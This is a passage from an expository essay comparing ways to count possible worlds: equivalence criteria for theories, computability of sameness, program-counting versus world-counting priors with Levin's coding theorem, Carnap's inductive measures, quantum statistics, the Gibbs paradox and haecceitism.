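For a single finite set, the definitional test depends only on symmetries, which are the renamings that leave a structure unchanged. Two structures pass if some pairing of their elements makes their symmetries coincide. When the structure consists of the ring's cells, their colours and the relation "is just to the right of", the all-white and all-black rings each have four symmetries, the alternating ring has two, and the others have only the trivial one. Under mutual definability there are therefore three worlds, the same three groups that the cycle lengths gave.

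In particular, it merges BWWW with BBWW. If we define "grey" as "black, or just to the right of a black cell", the grey cells of BWWW form the pattern BBWW. Conversely, only one cell in BBWW is black with a white cell on its left, and marking that cell alone gives BWWW. Each definition depends only on a cell and its neighbour, so the computational test already merges the two rings. Tegmark thinks real observers are roughly computational, because nobody can search the whole universe.

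The broader tests can merge many structures that isomorphism keeps distinct. According to Tegmark, there are 178,981,952 ways, up to isomorphism, to put one binary operation on a set of four elements. The definitional test leaves only 11 structures of any kind on four elements. Isomorphism alone reduces the 256 possible rules of change on four states to 19. Tegmark chooses isomorphism to define a mathematical structure, partly because compositional equivalence already merges two groups of 260 elements that mathematicians regard as different.

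A ring with one black cell and a ring with two are different worlds if "black" has a fixed meaning. In 1982, Lawrence Sklar argued more generally against Glymour that theories have physical interpretations, which a formal translation need not preserve. As Weatherall notes, the same mathematics describes stock prices and the motion of a pollen grain jostled in water, but the two theories are about different things.

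### A case where the criteria disagree

Hans Halvorson and James Weatherall developed a looser alternative, categorical equivalence. It represents a theory as a category, a collection of objects with arrows between them. The objects are the theory's models (the situations it allows), and each arrow maps one model's structure onto another's. Two categories are equivalent if a map from one to the other matches the arrows between any two objects one-to-one and reaches every object of the second, up to isomorphism. For physical theories, the map must also preserve predictions.

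One category has the 16 grids as objects, with an arrow for every rotation that turns one grid into another. A second category has one grid of each pattern, with the rotations that leave it unchanged as arrows: four for all-white, four for all-black, two for alternating, and one for each of the rest. The two categories are equivalent. If we leave the rotations out of the first category, it has 16 unconnected objects, and the equivalence fails. The two descriptions therefore agree by this criterion only after someone has decided that rotated grids represent the same situation.

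Even then it doesn't fix the prior. We could give the six patterns equal weights, or we could divide each of those weights by the number of arrows from the pattern to itself and rescale them to sum to 1. The alternating pattern gets 1/6 under the first prior and 2/16 under the second.

Newtonian gravity raises the same issue in real physics. In the standard version, a gravitational field accelerates bodies, while in a "geometrised" version there is no such field and bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. Andrzej Trautman showed in 1965 that every model of the standard theory corresponds to exactly one geometrised model with the same masses and trajectories, but several standard models can correspond to the same geometrised one. The theories make the same predictions, yet Glymour concluded that they are not equivalent, because definitional equivalence requires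 a unique translation in both directions.

Under categorical equivalence, the theories are equivalent if those several standard models count as the same situation, because arrows then connect them. Otherwise, Glymour's conclusion that the theories are not equivalent still holds. Weatherall supports this more flexible test with an example from electromagnetism, which physicists describe using either fields or potentials. Many potentials give the same field, so Glymour's argument would make these two different theories, although physicists use them interchangeably. The example is persuasive about electromagnetism, but it relies on physicists having already agreed which potentials are equivalent, and there is less agreement about gravity.

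*Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks the criteria for theoretical equivalence from weakest to strongest as empirical equivalence, categorical equivalence, Morita equivalence (a generalised form of definability), definitional equivalence and logical equivalence.

Categorical equivalence may be too weak. Laurenz Hudetz pointed out that we could replace every model with a featureless point and keep only the arrows. For the ring, this leaves two points with four arrows each, one with two, and three with one, so nothing distinguishes all-white from all-black. Weatherall replies that in a rich enough category the arrows may determine what is inside each object, but also argues, in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), that the arrows alone probably don't capture a theory's structure. *Found in Translation* (2025) makes the related complaint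 that without some form of mutual definability, it is unclear what we learn from a categorical equivalence.

*Dualities in Physics* (2025) argues that two formally equivalent theories with identical predictions describe the same world only if their interpretations also match. In a standard test case from string theory, a theory of a space with radius R translates into a theory of a space with radius 1/R. Dean Rickles takes such pairs to describe one underlying structure. Jeremy Butterfield replies that R and 1/R are different radii, so the two theories can contradict each other. A prior over bare mathematical objects can't settle this dispute, because the objects come without an interpretation.

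### Could a reasoner apply any of these tests?

A computer can check every pairing of the ring's cells or states. Coskey, Hamkins and Miller (2011) note in *The hierarchy of equivalence relations on the natural numbers under computable reducibility* that it is always computable whether two finite structures are isomorphic. This is not always computable for infinite worlds, even when a short program generates them.

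A general test for whether two programs have the same output would solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a program A that prints 0 forever and a program B that simulates P, printing a 0 after each step and switching to 1s if P stops. A and B have the same output exactly when P never stops. Schmidhuber's revising machines can still handle this case by answering "same" and changing to "different" if the outputs ever disagree.

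That method fails for arbitrary programs, because one of them may never produce its next bit. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, shows exactly how hard it is to decide whether two programs compute the same partial function (one that may be undefined for some inputs). For any program f, let g run f on its input and output 0 if f stops. Then g computes the same function as "always output 0" exactly when f stops on every input. Deciding sameness is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a program stops on every input, which no machine can do even if it may revise its answer finitely many times.

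Logicians grade such problems by the form of the question:

- Π⁰₁ questions have the form "for every number n, does a computable check succeed?"
- Π⁰₂ questions have the form "for every n, is there an m for which a computable check succeeds?"
- Σ¹₁ questions ask whether there is an infinite object, such as a pairing of all the elements of two worlds, that meets conditions about numbers.

A problem is complete for its grade if every other problem of that grade translates into it.

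| What we compare | Exact difficulty | Can a machine succeed by revising its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite structures, up to isomorphism | Computable | It has no need to |
| Functions computable in quadratic time | Π⁰₁-complete | Yes |
| Functions computed by arbitrary programs | Π⁰₂-complete | No |
| Infinite computable graphs, up to isomorphism | Σ¹₁-complete | No |

The result for quadratic-time functions comes from Ianovski, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory*. It shows that sameness can be undecidable even when the programs are guaranteed to be fast. The paper also considers an infinite counterpart of the ring's state cycles, a computable one-to-one rule under which every state eventually returns. Deciding whether two such systems are isomorphic is a Π⁰₂ problem.

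Isomorphism between computable structures, in which a program can decide whether any given elements are related, is Σ¹₁-complete for undirected graphs, for linear orders, and for arbitrary structures with at least one relation between two or more elements. *Classification from a Computable Viewpoint* (Calvert and Knight, 2008) states the result for graphs as folklore. According to *Automatic Structures*, isomorphism is also Σ¹₁-complete for computable trees, and even for structures simple enough for finite automata to check their relations. A tree that grows from one root, with finitely many steps to each node, meets the definition of a causal set. Recognising duplicate causal sets is therefore much harder in general than recognising duplicate programs.

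A reasoner has no general method for identifying all the programs that describe a given world. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) states Rice's theorem in terms of groups of programs that compute the same function. No algorithm can decide which programs belong to a given group, or to any union of groups except none and all of them. For cellular automata, *Conjugacy of one-dimensional one-sided cellular automata is undecidable* (2017) shows that no algorithm can decide whether one automaton contains another as a subsystem.

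The difficulty has already come up in physics. *Computability and Physical Theories* (Geroch and Hartle, 2018) discusses an approach to quantum gravity that averages over all possible four-dimensional spaces. To approximate the average, a computer would list the ways of gluing simple blocks together at n corners, discard those that don't form a proper space, and remove the duplicates. No program can do the last step in general, because it is undecidable whether two such constructions have the same topology.

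Geroch and Hartle add that the averages might still be computable in another way, or that the theory could keep the duplicates. Solomonoff's mixture keeps them, so there is no need to determine whether two programs describe the same world.

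## Counting programs or counting worlds

Solomonoff's mixture keeps every duplicate program, and each duplicate adds to the weight of the world it describes. One could instead give each world a single weight, however many programs describe it. Let x be the finite history of a world. Counting per program gives it

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x and halt

Counting per world gives it one weight, and the obvious choice is the weight of its shortest program alone:

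2^(−K(x))

If exactly three programs output x, with lengths of 10, 12 and 12 bits, then m(x) is 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹², which is 1.5 times 2^(−K(x)). Neither the m(x) weights nor the 2^(−K(x)) weights add up to 1 over all worlds, so a reasoner has to rescale them.

### The argument for counting each world once

The case against counting programs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A prior over worlds divides probability among the ways the world could be.
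2. Two programs with the same output describe the same way for the world to be.
3. So the number of programs that describe a world is irrelevant to its probability.

One reply is that adding up the programs already merges those that produce the same history. To find the chance that you live in universe x, Schmidhuber divides the prior probability of x by the total prior probability of all histories that contain you. Each history appears once in that total, whether one program or a million produce it. Counting per program therefore assigns one probability to each possible world, and the number of programs affects only the size of that probability. Similarly, a total of seven is a single result of throwing two dice, but it is six times as likely as a total of two because six throws produce it.

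A defender of the argument can answer that the six throws are different events, whereas no one selects programs at random. The comparison with dice works if Schmidhuber's Great Programmer exists and does select them at random. Choosing one program is then a different event from choosing another that produces the same history, so the second premise leaves out a real difference, although no inhabitant could detect it. Without a Great Programmer, programs are only descriptions, and a history is no more likely because it has more descriptions, just as a country is no more likely to have a king because its language has three words for "king".

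But this objection also counts against 2^(−K(x)). The length of a world's shortest description and the number of its descriptions are both facts about the language, and both depend on the chosen machine. The premises support giving each world one probability, which both rules do, but they don't determine what that probability should be. To reach the conclusion, we would have to add that a prior must ignore everything about how we describe a world, which would rule out program lengths too.

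### Levin's coding theorem

For finite histories the dispute makes only a limited difference, because of a theorem that Levin proved in the 1970s and Chaitin proved independently. The coding theorem states that

−log₂ m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + c

where c depends on the universal machine but not on x. So m(x) is never smaller than 2^(−K(x)) and never more than 2ᶜ times as large. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) gives the consequence in words: if many programs produce a string, a short program produces it too.

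The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program contributes one of the terms in the sum. For the right-hand inequality, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses the fact that the weights m(x) add up to at most 1, so each x can have a code word of about −log₂ m(x) bits that is not the beginning of any other code word. This code word together with a fixed decoder is a program for x.

No program can compute m(x) exactly, so the decoder has to construct the code as it discovers programs:

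1. Run all programs in turn. For each output, keep a running total of the weights of the programs that have printed it and halted.
2. Whenever the total for x passes a new power of one half, 2⁻ᵏ, reserve for x an unused stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, with length 2^(−(k+1)).
3. If 2⁻ᵏ is the largest power that x ever reaches, its reservations add up to at most 2^(−(k+1)) + 2^(−(k+2)) + … = 2⁻ᵏ. This is no more than m(x), so the reservations for all outputs fit into the interval.
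4. It takes k + 1 bits to write the address of the longest stretch reserved for x. Given this address, the decoder repeats the first two steps until it makes that reservation, and then prints x.

Suppose 2²⁰ programs (about a million), each 120 bits long, all print x. Their weights add up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so x gets a stretch of length 2⁻¹⁰¹. A 101-bit address and the decoder together then form another program that prints x.

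Every history has infinitely many programs, but most of them add very little to its total weight. Suppose the shortest program for x has 100 bits, and a 10-bit instruction makes the machine skip the self-delimiting block that follows. Each possible block gives another program for x. The weights of all the blocks add up to at most 1, so these programs together weigh at most 2⁻¹¹⁰, about a thousandth of the original program's 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

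The constant c doesn't have to be small. We can build a universal machine that behaves normally after an initial 0, but prints one favoured history after a 1 followed by any ten bits. That history has 1,024 programs of 11 bits. Counting per program gives it a weight of at least 1/2, while counting per world gives it 2⁻¹¹ if it has no shorter program. The coding theorem still holds on this machine, with c at least 10, because it excludes only a discrepancy that grows without limit as histories become more complex.

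### Histories that never end

The proof relies on programs that halt. Once a program halts, its output is final, so the decoder can permanently add the program's weight to the total for x. A program that outputs an infinite history never halts, so theorists often work with the history's finite beginnings. For these, the counterpart of m(x) is Solomonoff's M(x), which counts every program whose output begins with x. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) also calls M(x) the algorithmic probability. The matching complexity, Km(x), is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x.

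Levin conjectured that −log₂ M(x) and Km(x) also differ by at most a constant. Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983). The gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length for infinitely many strings. This function grows without limit, but very slowly. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* raises the bound to the order of log log of the length. For a string of a trillion bits, log₂ log₂ of the length is only about 5.

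The gap is at most 2 log₂ Km(x) bits plus a constant, according to a bound cited in Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2005). If Km(x) is 16,000 bits, Hutter's lower guess for the laws of physics, the limit is about 28 bits plus the constant. Levin also proved that the gap stays below some constant along any history that is random according to a computable law, although the constant depends on the history.

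A finite beginning isn't a world, since many worlds can share it. For complete histories, finite or infinite, Schmidhuber proves a result about machines that may revise their output only to something later in alphabetical order. Let P(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output settles on x, and measure K(x) on the same kind of machine. Then

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ C · K(x)² · 2^(−K(x))

for some constant C. The proof resembles that of the coding theorem, but the stretches of the interval move as programs revise their output. The program for x therefore has to specify the length of its address as well as the address itself, which accounts for the factor K(x)². Schmidhuber conjectured that a constant could replace this factor, both for these machines and for those that can't revise or can revise freely. For free revision he proves a weaker result. If such a machine can approximate a prior's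 cumulative probabilities, then any world that is likely under that prior has a fairly short description.

Truly random histories cause a more serious disagreement. Suppose a 20-bit instruction makes the machine read coin tosses forever and print each one. Counting per program gives the resulting endless histories a total weight of 2⁻²⁰, although each single history has a weight of zero. Almost none of these histories has a finite program, so K is infinite and counting per world also gives each of them a weight of zero. But counting per world assigns weight only to individual histories, so the whole set of patternless worlds has a probability of zero. Someone who counts per world can avoid this by treating the random law, rather than each history, as the world. Hutter's programs that compute a probability for every history already work this way.

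### Worlds given as lists

The two rules may disagree far more about worlds described by lists. In Hutter's world of tiny balls, every possible position has a number, and a program could describe the world by listing the numbers of the occupied positions in any order, without ever finishing. Let D(S) be the length of the shortest program that lists exactly the set S, and let R(S) be the probability that a random program does so.

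In 1977 Robert Solovay proved that

D(S) ≤ 3 · log₂(1/R(S)) + a much smaller term

Vereshchagin's *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets* reduced the constant from 3 to 2 for finite sets. *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) extended this result to all sets. The best possible constant is between 1 and 2, but its exact value is unknown.

Suppose a random program lists S with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem guarantees that S has a program of about 200 bits. If S has no program much shorter than that, counting per world makes S about 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than counting per program does. Nobody has shown whether such a set exists.

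The method of reserving stretches fails here because a partial list can always grow. A program that has listed 2 and 5 may be describing the set {2, 5}, or it may be about to add 9, so the decoder can never safely assign the program's weight to one set.

Shekhovtsov and colleagues show that infinite lists don't make the problem worse. If an infinite set is hard to describe but fairly likely to come from a random program, it has a finite subset with the same properties. The problem therefore reduces to a game on finite sets called "Cats versus Ants", in which the cats represent short programs and the ants random ones. A similar game underlies Solovay's method for finite sets, and a known lower bound for that game means the method can't improve on 2.

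### An idle register

So far the duplicates have been programs with exactly the same output. Worlds can also differ in a feature that affects nothing else. Suppose law A has a 100-bit program, and we add a register of ten bits that never change and never influence anything. It takes c bits to declare the register and ten more to specify its contents, so each of the 1,024 variants has a program of 110 + c bits. (This c has nothing to do with the coding theorem's constant.) Their total weight is

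1,024 × 2^(−(110 + c)) = 2^(−(100 + c))

which is the weight of a single program of 100 + c bits. The extra variants cancel the cost of specifying the register's contents, and the cost of declaring it remains. A register of a million bits would give the same total, apart from the bits needed to specify its size. The thousand lampshades that nearly doubled the weight of a lamp in Kosoy and Appel's theory are the extreme case, where c is zero.

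Suppose a rival, law B, has a 100-bit program and no register, and let c be 5. If these are the only programs, the weights are as follows.

| How we weight the worlds | Total for law A | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the weights of all programs | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2⁻¹⁰⁵ | 33 to 32 |
| Give each distinct history 2^(−K) | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2⁻¹⁰⁵ | 33 to 32 |
| Treat histories that differ only in the register as one world, with the weight of its shortest program | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 to 1 |
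| Give each distinct history the same weight, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,025 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,025 to 1 |

Counting per program and counting per world give the same result here, because every program has a different output. Merging the variants changes the odds by only 3%, but equal weights change them a thousandfold, because each variant then counts as much as the plain law.

We can also bound the variants' total weight without knowing how they are coded. Let d be the length in bits of an instruction that deletes the register from a finished history. Putting this instruction before any program for a variant gives a program for the plain world. These longer programs already count toward the plain world's m, so the variants together weigh at most 2ᵈ times as much as the plain world. The same argument applies to any idle feature that a short program can remove, however many forms it takes. Whether the naming of individuals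 is such a feature is a separate question.

Equal weighting works only within a finite family of worlds, and someone has to choose the family. The argument for it is that the 1,025 versions of law A are distinct possibilities and no evidence favours one over another. But if we allow registers of every length, there are infinitely many such worlds, and they can't all have the same positive probability. At most a thousand worlds can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and the same reasoning applies to any other positive number. Program weights don't require choosing a finite family, but they depend on which machine runs the programs.

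### When the choice changes a forecast

A factor that multiplies the weight of every remaining world equally cancels when we rescale the probabilities. If law B can also have a ten-bit register, then both laws have 1,025 versions and are equally probable even under equal weights. The choice between counting programs and counting worlds matters when the factor differs between worlds that predict different things. Suppose two worlds fit everything so far and have equally long shortest programs, but one has duplicate programs that raise its total weight eightfold. Counting per world gives each a probability of 50%, while counting per program gives the one with duplicates 8/9, or about 89%.

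The bound on Solomonoff's losses also limits how much such differences can increase them. If merging duplicates cuts a hypothesis's weight to an eighth, the bound relative to that hypothesis rises by three bits in total. Sterkenburg notes, however, that for each pair of Solomonoff-type predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge.

Hutter compares M with a predictor that uses only the shortest program for each possible continuation. He considers this predictor simpler than M and closer to the spirit of Occam's razor, but it can predict very badly. His counterexample is a universal machine on which a program of 64 zeros prints zeros forever. Every other 64-bit program, except the string of 64 ones, prints a different number of zeros and then a 1. After reading 64 ones, the machine behaves like an ordinary universal machine, so any program for the ordinary machine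 will run on this one if given that 64-bit prefix.

Here is a version with three bits instead of 64, leaving out the programs that begin with 111.

| Zeros seen so far | Programs that print 0 next | Programs that print 1 next | Chance of a 1, counting all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Until six zeros have appeared, the shortest programs for a 0 and for a 1 are both three bits long, so the shortest-program rule doesn't favor either. With 64-bit programs the tie lasts for 2⁶⁴ − 2 steps, and the rule can be wrong at every step even though the sequence is all zeros. M includes all the programs, and the probabilities it assigns to a 1 over the same steps add up to only about 44.

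Each program in the table prints a different history, so counting per world gives every history the same weight as counting per program and produces the same forecasts. The shortest-program rule fails because it keeps only one of the worlds that would continue in a given way, so its failure is not an argument against counting per world. Someone who counts per world should merge programs with the same output and then add up the remaining worlds.

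The shortest-program rule also has a problem with random data. The weights it compares are always powers of one half, so after rescaling, its probability for a 1 can only be a number such as 1/5, 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. If the true chance is 5/12, the forecast is always wrong by at least 1/12. Using 2^(−K) directly on the beginnings of a history is worse, because K is the length of the shortest program that prints a string and then stops. A row of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) zeros has a shorter description than most slightly shorter rows. The longer beginning would therefore get more probability than a shorter one it contains, which is impossible. Hutter concludes that two priors can be close while their forecasts are not.

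Decisions also depend on the odds. Suppose laws A and B fit all the evidence but disagree about the next experiment, and a gamble wins 1 unit if A is true and loses 100 if B is. A reasoner with odds of 33 to 32 in favor of A should refuse. A reasoner who gives equal weight to every setting of the idle register has odds of 1,025 to 1, expects to gain about 0.9 units, and should accept. That reasoner would reach even odds only if law B assigned new data about a thousand times the probability that law A did.

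## Permuted individuals: one possibility or many

Suppose two individuals swap all their properties and relations. If the result counts as a different world, a prior has to give weight to both worlds. In 1945, nearly two decades before Solomonoff published his theory, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out how much it matters whether the two are counted separately.

### Carnap's two measures

Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic*, distinguishes two ways to describe a world. A state description specifies which properties each individual has. A structure description groups together all the state descriptions that differ only by a permutation of the individuals. If the language contains properties but no relations, a structure description specifies only how many individuals there are of each kind. Three individuals, each black or white, have eight state descriptions but only four structure descriptions.

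| Black individuals | State descriptions | Weight of each state, if all states are equal | Weight of each state, if all structures are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | BBB | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | BBW, BWB, WBB | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | BWW, WBW, WWB | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | WWW | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two individuals are black, which leaves BBB and BBW. If all states have equal weight, the chance that the third is black is 1/2, the same as before anyone looked. If all structures have equal weight, BBB has weight 1/4 and BBW has weight 1/12, so the chance is 3/4.

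In Carnap's example there are 101 individuals, and the first 100 observed are black. The chance that the last is black is still 1/2 if all states get equal weight, but 101/102 if all structures do. Carnap rejected equal weight on states, which he thought Ludwig Wittgenstein had proposed in the *Tractatus*, because a reasoner who used it would never learn from experience.

This isn't evidence that permuted worlds are a single world, because merging worlds doesn't determine their weights, as with the ring of four cells. We would learn if we kept all eight states as distinct worlds and used the weights in the last column, but not if we merged them into four worlds with weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. A program prior also allows learning without merging anything, since a short program prints a long row of Bs. Carnap defended equal weight on structures only by its good consequences. He thought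 the principle of indifference couldn't justify it, because structure descriptions are conspicuously unlike one another.

His measure also depends on the vocabulary. If s₁ of s observed individuals have a property, the chance that the next one has it is

(s₁ + w) / (s + k)

where k is the number of kinds of individual that the language can distinguish and w is the number of those kinds that have the property. For black and white, k is 2 and w is 1, which gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4. If we add a second property to the language, such as being hard or soft, and nobody ever checks it, k becomes 4 and w becomes 2. The chance that the third individual is black falls to 4/6, or 2/3. Equal weight on structures therefore removes the effect of names but not of idle properties.

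### Two particles in two boxes

Physicists face a similar choice when they count the states of a gas. In a simple example, two particles of the same kind are distributed between two boxes, where each box stands for one state a particle can be in.

| Type of counting | Both left | One in each | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell–Boltzmann (permuted arrangements count separately) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
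| Bose–Einstein (permuted arrangements count once) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fermi–Dirac (the same, and no two particles share a state) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Experiments support the second row for photons and the third for electrons. Max Planck needed the Bose–Einstein count in 1900 to fit the spectrum of heat radiation. Satyendra Nath Bose applied it to particles of light in 1924, and Albert Einstein extended it to gases of atoms. For N particles and C states, the number of arrangements is

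(N + C − 1)! / (N! (C − 1)!)

instead of Cᴺ, where N! is N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The same formula gives Carnap's number of structure descriptions for N individuals of C kinds. His rule for predictions carries over too. If the first particle is in the left box, the chance that the second is also there is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, and half of that is the 1/3 in the table. Bosons, the particles that follow this count, therefore bunch together more than independent particles would.

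### The Gibbs paradox

The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs proposed counting permuted arrangements as one even in classical physics. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microscopic states that a gas could be in, given what we can measure about it. Suppose we remove a partition that divides a container in half, with 50 particles of the same gas on each side. Nothing measurable changes, and we could slide the partition back in, so the entropy should hardly change. But each particle now has twice as much room, so if we count states by which particle is where, their number grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. This conflict is one form of the Gibbs paradox.

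In 1902 Gibbs suggested treating all permutations of identical particles as the same state, which divides the number of states of N particles by N!. Before we remove the partition, we divide by 50! for each side, and afterwards by 100!. The number of states then grows by a factor of only

2¹⁰⁰ × 50! × 50! / 100! ≈ 12.6

The small increase remains because the two sides no longer need to hold exactly 50 particles each, and it is negligible in a real gas. The philosopher of physics Simon Saunders writes in *The Gibbs Paradox* (2018) that Gibbs's only explicit argument for the change was that it gave the right answer.

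A method that treats permuted states as distinct gives the right answer too. Paul Ehrenfest and Viktor Trkal introduced it in 1920, and Nico van Kampen later defended a version of it. For this container, the method also counts the 100!/(50! × 50!) ways to choose which 50 particles were on the left before we removed the partition. Including these in the initial count makes the increase 12.6, as in Gibbs's method. Dieks (2014), in *The Logic of Identity*, concludes that the paradox has nothing to do with whether particles have a fundamental identity.

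The calculation supports Dieks on that point, since both methods give the same number. But Gibbs's method is more general, because the alternative requires a fixed total number of particles. As an example where the number changes, Saunders gives a hot plasma of neutrons that cools into protons, electrons, antineutrinos and light nuclei.

### What quantum statistics can establish

Many physicists, including Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, drew the stronger conclusion from Bose–Einstein and Fermi–Dirac counting that quantum particles lose their individuality. Hermann Weyl wrote that one cannot "demand an alibi of an electron". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) calls this the Received View. On this view, quantum particles follow different statistics from classical ones because exchanging them doesn't produce a new arrangement.

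Saunders, in *On the Explanation for Quantum Statistics*, shows that this can't be the whole explanation, because identifying permuted states makes no difference to classical statistics. We can plot one classical particle's position along the bottom of a square and the other's up the side, so that the four quarters are the four arrangements in two boxes. Identifying permuted states amounts to folding the square along its diagonal. The two quarters with one particle in each box land on top of each other and make one full quarter. The quarters for "both left" and "both right" fold onto themselves, so each keeps half its area. The areas are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so the probabilities are still 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

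Quantum states are discrete, so there is no area to halve. After the identification, three states remain and each counts as one.

| | Permuted states distinct | Permuted states identified |
|---|---|---|
| Classical particles | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Quantum particles | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The difference disappears when there are many more states than particles. If each box contains m quantum states instead of one, the chance of finding one boson in each box is m/(2m + 1). That is 1/3 for one state, 10/21 for ten, and close to 1/2 for a thousand.

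The philosopher Steven French argues that even the bottom right entry is compatible with particles that are individuals but have fewer states open to them. The laws of quantum mechanics never turn a symmetric state, one that exchanging the particles leaves unchanged, into any other type. If the particles started in a symmetric state, neither "first left, second right" nor the reverse was ever available to them on its own. Only a symmetric combination of the two was available, so it counts once. *The game of metaphysics* (2024) likewise holds that one can always treat quantum particles as individuals and explain the statistics by their properties.

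Nick Huggett, another philosopher of physics, reached a similar conclusion about classical particles. One can describe a gas by listing which particle has which position and velocity, or only how many particles have each combination. Huggett pointed out that no experiment favours either description, and took the choice to have no empirical content. Saunders (2013), in *Indistinguishability*, objects that the choice does have empirical content in quantum theory, where using the full set of states instead of the symmetric ones changes the predictions. He adds that it is better to connect a metaphysical claim with physics where we can than to protect it from any possible effect on physics.

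French's argument shows that the statistics don't logically require permuted worlds to be identical. But it is less simple than treating them as identical, because it posits a difference between two arrangements and then adds a restriction that prevents the difference from ever showing. The statistics also don't determine a prior over worlds. Physicists established the 1/3 by measuring matter and radiation within one world, and a reasoner with almost any prior could learn it from the same data. Nobody can sample worlds to find out how often each kind occurs.

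### Symmetric worlds have fewer labelled versions

The table for three individuals illustrates a general formula. A structure with n elements has

n! / |Aut|

labelled versions, where Aut is the set of its symmetries (the renamings that leave it unchanged) and |Aut| is their number. There are n! ways to attach n names, but two of them give the same labelled version whenever a symmetry turns one into the other. For N individuals sorted into kinds, the symmetries are the permutations within each kind, and the formula becomes Carnap's N!/(N₁! … Nₖ!). Carnap restricted most of his theory to properties, partly because he knew of no way to count the structures of a language with relations.

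The formula also works for relations. Here are the graphs with three vertices, where any two vertices may or may not have an edge between them.

| Graph | Symmetries | Labelled versions | Probability, if labelled versions are equal | Probability, if structures are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 6 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| One edge | 2 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Two edges | 2 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Triangle | 6 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

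Equal weight on labelled versions therefore favours worlds with few symmetries, and the bias grows quickly with size. On six vertices there are 32,768 labelled graphs but 156 structures. Some structures have no symmetry except leaving every vertex in place, so they have 720 labelled versions each, while the graph with no edges has one. The growth model for causal sets has a related bias towards worlds with more possible birth orders.

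In a prior over programs, the names of individuals are like the contents of an unused register. Counting each labelled version of a structure separately favours structures with more versions. But specifying one version of a known structure takes about log₂(n!/|Aut|) bits, where n is the number of individuals and |Aut| is the number of symmetries of the structure. The more versions a structure has, the less weight each one gets, so the bias mostly cancels.

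### Haecceitism

Haecceitism, from the medieval Latin for "thisness", is the view that two possible worlds can agree in all their qualities and relations and still differ in which individuals have them. On this view, swapping two individuals can yield a different world.

This claim is about permuting whole histories, not moving things around within one. The physicist Abraham Pais imagined someone switching two identical balls on a table while you have your eyes closed. The table looks the same afterwards, but the balls have moved, and a complete history includes their paths. Both sides can agree that this history differs from one in which the balls never moved. They disagree about whether there is another world with exactly the same paths, in which each ball follows the other's path from beginning to end.

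The best argument for haecceitism comes from Robert Adams, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) recounts. He imagines a universe that contains only two perfectly similar globes, Castor and Pollux. In one possible future Castor ceases to exist and Pollux goes on forever, and in another the reverse happens. No qualitative description distinguishes the two futures. But they differ for a person on Castor who has an exact twin on Pollux, because that person is annihilated in the first and the twin in the second.

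A second argument, due to Roderick Chisholm, exchanges two men's lives gradually. Adam could have lived to 931 instead of 930, and Noah to 949 instead of 950. If we continue in small enough steps, each man ends up with the other's entire life, in a world that otherwise looks the same. This argument is weaker, because one can accept each step but deny that what would have been possible for a slightly different Adam is possible for the actual one.

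On the other side, Graeme Forbes asks us to suppose that the tower in Paris is a different tower, but everything else is the same, including the metal, design, designer and history. It is hard to see what this could mean. If haecceitism is true, such differences are facts that nothing else in the world explains. Generalists go further and hold that the basic facts are only about which qualities occur and how they are arranged, so there are no individuals to swap. A haecceitist can reply that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that Forbes assumes what he needs to prove when he demands an explanation in terms of qualities.

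Adams's example doesn't require two worlds. It can be described as a single world in which one globe vanishes and the other doesn't, with a twin on each who doesn't know which globe they are on. The uncertainty is then about one's place in the world, which falls under the bridge rule. David Lewis called a similar proposal haecceitism "on the cheap". A single world can represent several possibilities for a person, because each twin's life is a way the other's could have gone.

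The number of worlds still matters if we give them equal weight. Suppose the only alternative to one globe vanishing is that both survive. A haecceitist counts three worlds, and one globe vanishes in two of them, so each inhabitant's chance of annihilation is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Someone who counts the two permuted futures as one has two worlds, so the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Someone can also be a haecceitist about some things and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person might accept that twins could have swapped lives but deny that moving all the matter in the universe five feet to one side would produce a different world.

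## Spacetime symmetries and the hole argument

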